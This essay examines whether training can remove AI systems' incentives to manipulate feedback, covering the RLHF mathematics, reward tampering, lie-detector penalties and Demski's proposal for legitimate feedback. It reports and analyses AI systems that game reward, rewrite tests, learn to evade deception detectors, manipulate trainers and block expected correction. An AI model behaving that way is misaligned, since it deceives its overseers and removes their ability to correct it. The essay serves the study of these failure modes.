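# Whether training can eliminate incentives to manipulate feedback in advanced AI systems

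## How feedback can reward its own manipulation

Feedback is any evaluation that developers use to change an AI system, such as a score, a star rating, a choice between two answers or a correction. Training on feedback makes highly rated behaviour more frequent and poorly rated behaviour rarer. This works only as well as the ratings reflect the quality they should measure, and a capable system can sometimes influence how well they do. Feedback manipulation means raising or steering feedback by influencing its source, rather than by doing better at what the feedback should measure. For example, a chatbot asked to fix a spreadsheet manipulates its feedback if it gets five stars by working on the user's mood instead of fixing the spreadsheet.

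Researchers have proposed several ways for training itself to remove the incentive to manipulate feedback. A system might learn to discount feedback that it obtained by manipulation. Trainers might penalise the parts of a system that gain influence by causing their own good ratings, or collect feedback so that manipulation gains nothing. Judging any of these proposals requires knowing how a rating changes a system's behaviour.

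### From a rating to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train on numerical feedback. The system (researchers call it an agent) takes an action, and a number, the reward, comes back. Training pushes the system to increase that number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions; in a neural network the rule sits in a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. The agent tries various actions, and the training algorithm then nudges the parameters so that the actions with high reward become more probable. One common form of the nudge, the policy gradient, is

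$$\Delta\theta \propto R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ the reward that followed. The right-hand factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a$ more likely, and $R$ determines how far they move. $R$ usually includes all the reward from that point to the end of the task, so an action that earns no immediate reward can still become more likely if it leads to good rewards later.

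A program can compute the reward for a board game, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. People cannot simply rate everything either, because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model, which learns from a limited number of human judgements and then supplies rewards automatically. In the version that OpenAI and DeepMind presented in 2017, a person watched two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. These choices trained the reward model, which in turn trained the agent. DeepMind (2017) reported that the person had to review only around 0.1% of what the agent did. Language models are now trained in much the same way, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. This process is the core of what Lambert (2025) calls the canonical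 recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The reward model learns by reducing an error. If a person preferred answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for the prompt $x$, the error is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The error is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then trains to maximise the score, minus a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective as

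$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

in which $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the price of it. A high $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it began. It does not change which answers score best.

### Why the learner cannot tell an earned rating from an induced one

None of these formulas has a place for the way in which a rating came about. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent always receives the true reward, whatever it does. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a DeepMind report, call this the secure feedback assumption and drop it. In their model a feedback provider issues the true feedback $D$, but the agent receives

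$$\tilde{D} = c(S, K, D)$$

where $K$ is the agent's query and $S$ is the state of the world after the agent has acted. The function $c$ stands for corruption: everything that can happen to feedback on its way, including a change in the mind of the person who gives it. Because the agent's actions help to determine $S$, they can also affect the corruption.

Suppose a careful answer gets an 8 because it solved the user's problem, and a manipulative one gets an 8 because it talked the user out of noticing the problem. Training updates the parameters equally strongly towards each. If the manipulative answer gets a 9, training favours it. More data from the same users will not help, because a learner that predicts their ratings perfectly will still predict a 9 for the manipulative answer. To distinguish the two cases, the learner needs something besides the rating, such as a second source of information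 that the agent cannot influence or an assumption about how ratings arise.

While a language model trains against a fixed reward model, no person reads its answers, so it has nobody to manipulate. But if a trick fooled the people whose comparisons trained the reward model, the reward model has learned to reward that trick and will keep doing so across millions of answers that no human sees. Kumar and colleagues note that learning only from data collected in advance may remove most opportunities to tamper. But they expect real developers to alternate between collecting data, training and deploying, which brings the opportunities back.

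### What a system can corrupt

The simplest way to manipulate feedback is to change what the evaluator sees. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the human judges seeing the scene from only one angle. The fix was easy. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* reports that adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue solved this particular problem.

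A system can also change the evaluator. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that encourages its user towards addictive games, because a dependent user's preferences are easier to predict and satisfy. The user's ratings rise, and by the end they are sincere. Making the assistant's behaviour easier to see would not help, because the user already sees it clearly. It is also hard to specify what went wrong. Kumar and colleagues judge the assistant against the idealised preferences the user would have had before any manipulation, which nobody can observe directly.

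An AI can also corrupt the mechanism that carries the feedback, or the record of the feedback, which is called tampering. In one hypothetical example, an AI that runs a trading firm subtly changes the function that computes the firm's net profit. Wang and colleagues describe an everyday software version, in which an agent that has to pass a test rewrites the test. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also applies the word to false inputs, such as a picture of a diamond that an agent tapes to its own camera lens to collect the reward for finding diamonds.

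The distinction blurs in practice, but it matters because the defences differ. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand but would not help a user whose tastes have shifted. Securing the server that stores the ratings protects the record but leaves the raters as open to influence as before.

A related problem arises when a model exploits a flaw already in the evaluation, without influencing anyone. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, reward models learn this preference, and language models then pad their answers, as Wang and colleagues recount. Researchers often call both problems "reward hacking", but a perfect description of what people want would fix the padding and would not stop an agent from seizing the channel through which it receives that description.

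### Incentives and motives

An incentive is what a training process or objective favours, whether or not the system wants it. Everitt and colleagues, who use causal diagrams to identify incentives, say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. This test concerns the objective and the environment, not the system's motives, which are what the trained system itself acts to bring about.

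A system can have an incentive to manipulate its feedback without learning to do so. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a selection process. A network contains many patterns of computation that influence its actions, and training strengthens those whose actions led to reward. Suppose a coding system's reward depends on the number of tests it passes, and some of the tests are wrong. Training will favour a pattern that also satisfies the faulty tests over one that aims only at correct code, but only if the system tries the exploit during training. According to the essay, many current models probably finish training without some of the hacks that their rewards would favour, because they never found them.

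Systems that behave identically can also have different motives. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that a system that wants reward, a system that wants to get through training to pursue some later goal, and a system with a bundle of narrow habits may all exploit the same faulty tests. They would behave differently once in use. The system with narrow habits may be harmless where those habits do not apply, while the system with a later goal might try to disable its overseers. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* warns against assuming that a trained system will primarily value its reward signal. He describes reward as chiselling grooves into the agent. Whether systems do come to seek reward is an empirical question. An objective that creates no incentive to manipulate feedback therefore does not guarantee a system with no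 motive to do so, particularly if the motive formed earlier, under another objective.

### Suppressing a behaviour without removing the incentive

Training can reward manipulation when the feedback an action receives differs from its actual value. Suppose an honest action is worth 6 to the people it serves and receives feedback of 6, while a manipulative action is worth 2 to them and receives feedback of 9. Training on this feedback favours the manipulative action by 3 points, even though it is worth 4 less to them.

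Now the trainers add a detector, which catches the manipulation with probability $p$, and subtract a penalty $c$ each time it does. The manipulative action receives $9 - pc$ on average. It loses its advantage only if $9 - pc < 6$, or $pc > 3$. With a penalty of 10, the detector has to catch more than 30% of cases.

| Action | Real worth | Feedback before penalty | Chance of detection | Average feedback after a penalty of 10 |
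|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | none | 6 |
| Crude manipulation | 2 | 9 | 50% | 4 |
| Borderline manipulation | 2 | 9 | 30% | 6 |
| Subtle manipulation | 2 | 9 | 10% | 8 |

With the penalty, crude manipulation no longer scores higher than honesty, but subtle manipulation still does, by 2 points, and training will reinforce it if the system ever tries it. The penalty also adds an incentive to avoid detection, since each percentage point cut from the chance of being caught raises the expected score by a tenth of a point.

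Raising the penalty helps up to a point. A penalty of 50 cuts the subtle version's score to 4. But if the detector also flags honest actions 5% of the time, the honest action's score falls to 3.5 and manipulation again scores higher. The deterrent effect depends on the penalty multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the detector flags manipulation and honest actions.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied an example of this problem. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activations and used it to decide which answers went to expensive simulated reviewers, who preferred the truth. The rest went to cheap simulated reviewers, who preferred lies. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability $p$, lying earns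 $2 - 3p$ on average. By this calculation, honesty should earn more than lying once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

Cundy and Gleave first used an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. The resulting models were overwhelmingly deceptive whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of one model's answers were lies, compared with 8% with a detector that caught 95%. The detector probably missed more of the model's lies than these rates suggest because the rates were measured on lies in the original dataset, and the model was free to write different ones. Almost all of the deceptive model's answers scored just low enough to pass the detector.

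Two changes kept models mostly honest under the same payoffs. The first was an algorithm that learns from fixed pairs of answers, which gives a model little chance to experiment and kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. The second was a larger penalty for drifting from the reference model, the $\beta$ of the RLHF objective, which brought deception towards zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. In both cases an undetected lie still earned the highest reward, but the models had not reached that answer in training. Cundy and Gleave write that their method "does not remove the incentive to lie". Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also found that detectors with random errors work about as well as an expected-value calculation predicts, while real detectors do worse than their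 accuracy suggests.

To remove the incentive, trainers would have to ensure that the manipulative action never receives more than 6, whether or not anyone notices the manipulation. If they could score the action with the judgement of someone it had not influenced, it would receive 2, and making the manipulation subtler would not raise its score. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss isolating or encrypting the reward process. They do not expect these defences to hold indefinitely against more capable agents, and they look instead for objectives under which tampering brings no gain.

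Any proposal for training manipulation away should be judged by which incentive it removes, what assumption it relies on, and what remains afterwards. The answers for the penalty of 10 are not very encouraging. It removes the advantage of any manipulation that the detector catches more than 30% of the time, assuming that the catch rate holds up once the system is trained against the detector. Subtler manipulation can still earn a payoff of up to 9, and the system keeps any motives it had already acquired.

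## Training an AI to discount feedback it obtained by manipulation

Ratings don't show how a system obtained them, so a system that learns only from ratings will prefer a manipulated 9 to an honest 8. AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes teaching the system a concept of legitimate feedback, meaning feedback that does not come from manipulating people or seizing the feedback mechanism. When evaluating a plan, the system would then give no weight to approval from people the plan would manipulate. Demski describes the idea in his essay *Legitimate Deliberation* and in a post in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*.

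Demski considers systems that can predict how their trainers will respond. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a manipulative trick only after the system has tried it. But a system with foresight could choose manipulation at the first opportunity, because it could predict what its trainers would conclude.

### Believing what it expects to learn

Demski starts from the reflection principle, a rule that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for how people should regard their own future opinions. Someone who knows that tomorrow they will be 90% sure of rain at the weekend should be 90% sure of it today. If they think it equally likely that they will be 90% sure or 50% sure, they should be 70% sure today. In symbols, let $P_n(x)$ be the probability that a system gives to a statement $x$ at time $n$, and $P_m(x)$ the probability that it will give to $x$ at a later time $m$. The principle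 requires

$$P_n\big(x \mid P_m(x)=p\big)=p$$

In other words, if the system learned its own future opinion, it would adopt it. Averaging over all the values that $p$ might take gives

$$P_n(x)=\sum_p p\cdot P_n\big(P_m(x)=p\big)=E_n\big[P_m(x)\big]$$

so the current belief equals the expected future belief.

People have good reasons to break this rule. Demski would not defer to himself a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday, because he will have forgotten by then. Nobody should defer to the opinions they will hold when drunk, and courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk.

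Suppose an AI follows the principle perfectly. Its future self includes any version that results from longer reasoning, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or a new training run in the same model family. Trainers control the fine-tuning and the training runs, so they largely determine the AI's future beliefs, including those about what it ought to do.

Demski describes an AI that predicts on Tuesday what its trainers will teach it on Wednesday. As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose it sees a 90% chance that they will leave it 95% sure that it should have shut down on Tuesday, and a 10% chance that they will leave it only 20% sure. Its confidence on Tuesday that it should shut down must then be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%, so it shuts down immediately. In Demski's contrasting case, the AI expects its trainers to say "shut down now" on Wednesday, so it spends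 Tuesday making whatever preparations it thinks appropriate and waits for the instruction.

This is a stronger kind of obedience than some other designs offer. An AI might accept correction only because it is unsure what people want and can learn from them. Once it thinks it has learned everything they can teach it, it has no reason to defer. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Demski thinks the reflection principle solves this problem in a narrow sense, because the AI acts on its trainers' predictable conclusions before they reach them. He compares the AI to a phone call from the future. If people are going to decide that some behaviour was a mistake, the AI already avoids it.

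### Why the same AI would manipulate its trainers

The reflection principle makes no exception for the way in which a future opinion comes about. Applied to a plan $a$, it becomes

$$V_{\text{now}}(a)=E\big[V_{\text{later}}(a)\mid a\big]$$

where $V_{\text{later}}(a)$ is the value that the AI will give to the plan once it has carried the plan out and its trainers have responded. If the plan includes talking the trainers into approving of it, they will teach the AI that the plan was good. The AI foresees this, so it already considers the plan good and goes ahead. It could also take control of the feedback mechanism and use it to teach itself that taking control was right.

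The AI in this example doesn't have to want approval to manipulate its trainers. It treats its future lessons as information about what is good, and it trusts lessons from manipulated trainers as much as any others. An honest plan may produce trainers who approve of honesty, while a manipulative plan produces trainers who approve of manipulation. The trainers would then approve of whichever plan produced them, and the AI picks the plan with the higher score.

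Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. Demski writes that an AI that follows the reflection principle perfectly is "not corrigible at all" in a practical sense.

### Trusting only legitimate feedback

Demski attributes the problem to this AI regarding all feedback as legitimate. He would train it to accept its future beliefs selectively, according to how legitimate their origins are likely to be. He pictures an envelope around the states of the world in which the AI would go on receiving legitimate feedback. Manipulating the trainers would take the world outside the envelope, so the AI does not believe the conclusions it would reach there. The discount applies only to feedback that the AI anticipates, so feedback that trainers have already given still counts.

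A small example with invented numbers shows how large the discount has to be. An AI is choosing between an honest plan, which it values at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a manipulative plan, which it values at 0.1 by its present standards. If it carried out the manipulative plan, its trainers would afterwards rate that plan 0.95. Let $q$ be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that this later rating would be legitimate. A simple rule is to give the later rating a weight of $q$ and the present standards the remaining weight:

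$$V(\text{manipulative})=0.95\,q+0.1\,(1-q)=0.1+0.85\,q$$

This is more than 0.4 when $q$ is above 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35.

| $q$ | Value of the manipulative plan | Value of the honest plan | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | Manipulative |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.4 | Manipulative |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 | Honest |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.4 | Honest |

The top row shows the AI that always follows the reflection principle. For an AI that discounts feedback it obtained by manipulation, more persuasive manipulation makes little difference. Even if the trainers ended up giving the plan a perfect 1, the AI would choose it only if $q$ was above a third. But this depends on the scale having a maximum. On an open-ended scale, a later rating of 10 would be enough for the AI to choose the plan at a $q$ of just 0.03.

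Under a detection penalty, an AI benefits from hiding its manipulation. With the discount, hiding it gains the AI nothing, because the AI judges its own plan and knows how the plan works. The discount removes the incentive for any manipulation that the AI recognises as such, provided that its present standards rate the plan poorly. Other designs, which judge every plan by a present standard, rely more on that last condition.

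The AI's estimate of $q$ is the weak point. Suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, mistakes ten manipulative ones for legitimate ones, and gives those ten the highest scores. If it always takes the best-scoring plan, it will manipulate every time, even though it misjudged only one plan in a thousand. Demski expects an AI that maximises people's endorsement to exploit corner cases like this. As a partial remedy, he mentions having the AI "quantilize", or choose at random from some top fraction of the options. If the AI chose this way from its best 1,000 plans, it would manipulate 1% of the time, but it would also usually pass over the best honest plan.

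### Why reward alone cannot rule out manipulation

The discount affects how the AI plans but not how training changes the AI. If misled raters give a persuasive habit a 9, the policy gradient will strengthen that habit, whatever the AI has learned about legitimacy. Trainers therefore also need a way to correct the parts of a system that benefit from manipulation, and Demski argues that reward cannot provide one.

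A learning system might hypothesize that its trainers want answers that help the user (the helpfulness hypothesis) or that they want whatever answers they reward (the reward hypothesis). For most answers, the two hypotheses predict the same reward. When a trainer rewards a bad answer by mistake, only the reward hypothesis predicts this correctly, so the system gives that hypothesis more weight.

Suppose the trainers then notice some manipulation and give it a reward of −1 to teach the system that manipulation is wrong. This is also consistent with the reward hypothesis, which now includes the fact that manipulation earns −1 when trainers notice it. No reward the trainers send can count against that hypothesis. The two hypotheses recommend different actions once the system can take over the reward channel, and by then a correction may come too late.

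Demski calls this partial feedback, because it reaches only some parts of the system. Partial feedback can be a reward or a score for whether the system's predictions come true, but a hypothesis can also score well by making predictions that influence events. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a related failure in which a system answers questions with whatever a human observer would believe, even when the system has better information. Trainers will not notice this failure if they can check the answers only against what a human observer would believe.

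Complete feedback lets trainers give feedback on every part of the system, including its hypotheses. Demski explains this with logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to statements that works like a prediction market. Small programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements, the prices serve as the system's probabilities, and traders that make money gain influence. Trainers with complete feedback can add any trader to this market, including one that cancels out the bets of a trader they distrust. They can therefore tell the system directly that "whatever gets rewarded is good" is false.

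According to Demski, complete feedback is in some sense necessary for safety, because without it there will always be some harmful hypotheses that no feedback can rule out. But it is far from sufficient, because trainers still have to find the harmful hypotheses, some of which may gain influence by manipulating the trainers, and teach the system a robust concept of legitimacy.

The claim that complete feedback is necessary holds only for systems that can form a very wide range of hypotheses. A commenter on Demski's post suggested choosing an AI's world model from a class too limited to contain scheming hypotheses. Developers can also keep a system from discovering a manipulative strategy, as Cundy and Gleave did, though the incentive to manipulate remains.

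The same commenter raised a more awkward problem. If training continually adjusts a system to reduce some error, and trainers make a change that increases the error, the system may learn a way around the change during further training. For example, trainers may tell the system that the reward hypothesis is false, but the system will still predict rewards more accurately if it keeps something like that hypothesis. The trainers would want the system to keep predicting what people will reward but stop treating this as a definition of good. The commenter thought that logical induction was a poor model for this, because it deals with beliefs, whereas corrigibility concerns desires. Demski replied that beliefs are a type of decision, since they can affect the world when people act on them. He is probably right that a safe system has to take responsibility for the effects of its predictions, but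 he does not explain how trainers could change a system's values without damaging its knowledge.

The hypotheses inside a neural network are not separate programs that trainers can add or outbid, so for now complete feedback exists only in a mathematical model.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Demski does not define manipulation. He suspects that legitimacy is as complicated as human values, and his tentative list of its signs includes logical validity, fair trials, opportunities to object and reasoning that does not aim at a particular conclusion. He therefore expects AIs to learn the concept gradually, through joint research with people. But an AI might influence the people who teach it the concept.

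Suppose the trainers' examples of manipulation include lies and threats but not flattery. The AI flatters its trainers and counts their approval as legitimate. If someone later asks whether the AI should flatter people, the flattered trainers may well say yes, which will reinforce the AI's mistake. An AI that already understood flattery as manipulation would have disregarded that answer. Feedback can correct many errors in an AI's concept of manipulation, but it cannot reliably correct an error that lets the AI influence the people giving the feedback.

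Demski hopes that results from learning theory could make an AI cautious in cases like this. The AI would keep track of all the concepts of manipulation that fit its training, and be careful where they disagree. If $q$ were 0.5 under one concept and 0.05 under another, the AI would use 0.05 and reject the manipulative plan. At least one of the concepts would still have to count flattery as manipulation.

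*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) argues that a list of forbidden methods could never be enough. In its example, an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire does not have time to look through every album, so the valet could sway the will by putting pictures that favour one nephew on top. Choosing a representative selection seems better, but the billionaire might say that he cares only about kindness when the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit this with a little coaxing. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him, or whether the photos should reflect a preference he has not admitted. If the billionaire wants to learn what makes a good charity, the valet has even more power, because many different lessons would fit the billionaire's vague ideas.

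An AI might be able to convince anyone of anything in an enjoyable hour of conversation. Such an AI would not need lies or threats, so forbidding them would not limit what it could make people believe. Armstrong concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, which means comparing what a person ends up believing and valuing with an idealised version of those beliefs and values. The AI could make this comparison only if it already knew most of what people truly value, and Armstrong asks why it should not then pursue those values directly.

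Christiano, whose account of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied that it depends on what the AI is trying to do. He would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it said it was trying to make him believe something, he could tell it to stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies. He argued that the AI would need an elaborate set of lies to keep up the deception, and that nobody would consider this a borderline case. Armstrong was not fully convinced, because true answers can also mislead. An AI influencing the billionaire could truthfully say it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities.

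Christiano's test works well for deliberate manipulation, but training can also produce manipulation that the system didn't plan. If raters reward a warm, confident style that happens to make them less careful, the system may learn that style as a habit. If asked about its aims, it could honestly answer that it was trying to help. If only bad intentions made feedback illegitimate, the ratings it received would count as legitimate.

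Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, goes further than Armstrong and doubts that any principled line separates good counsel from manipulation. He considers several ways to draw one. An AI might compare what a person wants with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but telling someone a plain fact can also change what they want. It might give people information without caring what they conclude, but Byrnes thinks an AI cannot explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether the listener understands. Or it might rely on people's own sense of which conversations are good, but it could slowly shift that sense. Byrnes is concerned with a future AI whose motives resemble those of the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models.

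Some commenters on Byrnes's essay thought he was too pessimistic. They pointed out that some cases of manipulation are clear, and that a user could instruct an AI to report anything the user might consider manipulative. The user could then rule on the borderline cases. Another commenter answered that an AI with some other goal would look for ways to influence the user that neither the user nor the AI's own check would flag.

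Demski's proposal can tolerate a somewhat vague definition of manipulation. In the example with the two plans, the AI only needs an estimate of $q$ that stays below 0.35 when it manipulates. Rough judgement may be good enough for an AI that comes across borderline persuasion by chance, but it is much less likely to be enough for one that compares thousands of ways to phrase a request and picks the most effective.

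Another approach is to specify what must remain true of the people giving feedback, instead of defining manipulation. *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* contains a standard of this kind, according to a researcher's comment on *winners of ai alignment awards research contest*. The AI has to obey an instruction to shut down and avoid risky actions, and the human has to stay vigilant enough to give the instruction when in danger. Trainers could test vigilance by showing people dangerous situations and checking whether they respond, which is probably easier than identifying every kind of manipulation. But an AI could change a person's opinion of its work without making them less alert to danger.

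### Whether mistakes in the concept would shrink

Training is unlikely to get the concept of legitimacy exactly right at the start. Demski hopes that a roughly correct concept would improve, because an AI that mostly respects legitimate feedback would help people find its remaining faults. He models this on Christiano's argument that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts out corrigible enough would become more so.

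Success depends on whether each round of training shrinks the AI's error or increases it. For example, if every round removes a fifth of the error, about 11% remains after ten rounds. If the AI's faulty concept sways its trainers enough to increase the error by a tenth each round, the error is 2.6 times as large after ten. Demski admits that an AI that avoided many kinds of manipulation but missed some could easily be catastrophic. His argument therefore needs a measure of how good an approximate concept is that ensures a good enough one cannot lead to catastrophe, and he does not have one yet.

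A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* thought the main problem was that legitimacy is underdetermined. People disagree with each other, and with themselves from one day to the next, about how to settle conflicts between their values. On this view, there is no single concept of legitimacy for an AI to converge on. Slightly different starting points could lead it to different final concepts, and people who favoured one might reject another. The commenter recommended making gradual choices that seem legitimate at the time, without demanding guarantees.

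In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, Wei Dai replied to Christiano with an example of how an AI might go wrong without being dishonest. An AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy offers to take its user through the arguments for and against some value. It answers every question truthfully and explains the arguments so clearly that the user adopts a mistaken value. Dai asked whether the AI was supposed to be corrigible to the user as they were before the conversation or as they are now. If the standard is the original user, nothing corrects the AI after the user has changed their mind. If the standard is the current user, the AI can shift that standard by changing the user's values.

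Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they want, and he did not expect it to eliminate moral error. He agreed that protecting people from value drift was a separate problem, but considered it less urgent than corrigibility.

Drift of this kind could defeat the discount one step at a time. Suppose the AI in the earlier example puts $q$ at 0.3 for the approval it could win with a certain emotional appeal, so it does not make the appeal. It then argues, openly and sincerely, that such appeals are fair. Its trainers agree and teach it to put $q$ at 0.5. The appeal now scores 0.53 against 0.4 for the honest plan, so the AI makes the appeal. The AI considered each step legitimate at the time, but its original standards would have ruled out the result.

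Underdetermination is a bigger problem for some kinds of feedback manipulation than for others. Almost any concept of legitimacy would forbid an AI from seizing the server that stores its ratings, so training could reduce errors about tampering even if people disagree about which kinds of persuasion are legitimate. The hope for a basin of attraction is weakest for sincere influence on what people value, because that influence can change the trainers' own standards.

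### Ignoring correction or manipulating the trainers

An AI that can dismiss feedback as illegitimate may also dismiss valid feedback. Suppose an AI wrongly values a harmful plan at 0.8 and a safe alternative at 0.5. It predicts that its trainers, after a careful look, would rate the harmful plan 0.2. Under the same rule as before, the plan's value is

$$V(\text{harmful})=0.2\,q+0.8\,(1-q)=0.8-0.6\,q$$

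which is less than 0.5 only if $q$ is above 0.5. So the AI has to give the trainers' valid objection a $q$ above 0.5, and it has to give the manipulated approval in the earlier example a $q$ below 0.35. No single level of trust does both. If the AI put $q$ at 0.4 for all feedback, it would ignore the objection and manipulate the trainers as well. Making it more suspicious in general would stop the manipulation but leave it even less willing to listen. This is also the price of the cautious rule that always uses the lowest plausible $q$.

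The AI might also protect itself from feedback it regards as corrupt. By its current standards, accepting the objection would mean trading a plan worth 0.8 for one worth 0.5, so it has a reason to modify itself beforehand to block the correction. Demski warns that this would be very bad if the AI was wrong about which feedback was legitimate. He leaves open whether a design can remove both the incentive to block feedback and the incentive to manipulate people. His rule that the AI accepts all past feedback helps with corrections it has already received, but doesn't stop it from trying to prevent one it expects.

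Demski also considers it illegitimate for trainers to deliberately teach an AI false beliefs, though he wants the AI to trust its trainers highly and wants them to deserve that trust. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the complaint that safety researchers would worry whatever an AI did. If it resisted changes to its values, they could not correct it, and if it did not resist, someone could easily turn it evil. The essay defends corrigibility, arguing that people need to be able to change an AI's values. An AI that always accepted such changes would have no incentive to block correction, but its safety would depend entirely on who controlled its training.

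*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust as having no preference for modifying another agent, given the opportunity. An AI that trusted its trainers in this sense would not prefer to manipulate them or to interfere when they modified it. So far the theorems cover an easier case, in which an agent trusts its own later decisions. One theorem concerns an idealised agent that plans in advance what it will do in every situation. If only its outward behaviour affects how well it does, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could plan the same behaviour without the modification.

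An AI cannot use this shortcut with people, because it cannot make their decisions by planning its own. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is also unrealistic as a description of AI, because no powerful agent could work out its whole plan at once. They prove a similar result for an agent that makes one decision at a time, but only by assuming that its decisions fit together well. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for a weaker one.

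In January 2026 Demski reported in *understanding trust project update* that a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, had made an incremental improvement. It treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, whereas earlier work treated self-modification as a special type of action with guaranteed effects. He hoped that better theories of concepts would soon make it possible to describe corrigibility formally, even for an AI whose concepts change as it learns. In *Abram Demski*, his profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, he writes that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

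## Penalising hypotheses that reinforce themselves

An AI may discount approval won by manipulation when it plans, but any such approval it receives still affects its training. If a hypothesis about what people want starts with enough weight, it can cause people to give feedback that strengthens it. Demski treats this as a separate problem and leaves trainers to find and penalise such hypotheses.

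Suppose a personal assistant contains the hypothesis that users want it to make their decisions for them. At first, this is false for most users. But where the hypothesis guides the assistant's behaviour, users lose the habit of deciding, and after a few months they do ask the assistant to decide. Their requests confirm the hypothesis, which then guides more of the assistant's behaviour. This can happen without any part of the system planning it, because the assistant may contain many mistaken hypotheses, and learning strengthens the ones that happen to make users behave as the hypotheses predict.

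People can make even an arbitrary prediction come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people interacted repeatedly with an AI that predicted whether they would one-box or two-box, the two possible answers to a decision puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Participants did not know that the AI followed a fixed policy of always predicting one option or always predicting the other. When it always predicted two-boxing, its accuracy rose significantly as people adapted to it. When it always predicted one-boxing, its accuracy stayed about the same. The AI did not learn from the results, so the experiment did not test how people's choices would affect its later predictions. A system that learned from its own accuracy would have grown more confident that people two-box, even though its predictions had helped cause them to do so.

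### How fast such a hypothesis can grow

In the standard mathematics of learning from evidence, a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts events better than its rivals do:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{feedback}\mid\text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{feedback}\mid\text{rivals})}$$

Suppose a manipulative hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to the feedback that arrives each round, because it helped to cause that feedback, while its rivals assign 0.6. Its odds against them then grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. If it starts with 1% of the weight, it has 47% after 11 rounds and 57% after 12.

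Now suppose that the trainers sometimes catch the manipulation, and that in those rounds its odds halve instead of growing. If they catch it in a fraction $d$ of rounds, the logarithm of its odds changes by an average of

$$(1-d)\ln 1.5-d\ln 2$$

per round. This is negative only if $d$ is above $\ln 1.5/\ln 3$, or about 37%.

| Share of rounds in which trainers catch it | Typical change in its odds per round | Typical time until it leads |
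|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.50 | 12 rounds |
| 20% | × 1.20 | 25 rounds |
| 30% | × 1.08 | 61 rounds |
| 40% | × 0.97 | It shrinks |
| 50% | × 0.87 | It shrinks |

A hypothesis that shrinks in the long run can still get lucky early on and lead for a time. The chance of this is about 30% at a catch rate of 40%, and below 1% at a catch rate of 50%. Even a temporary lead could matter, because the leading hypothesis largely controls how the system behaves towards the people who are supposed to catch it.

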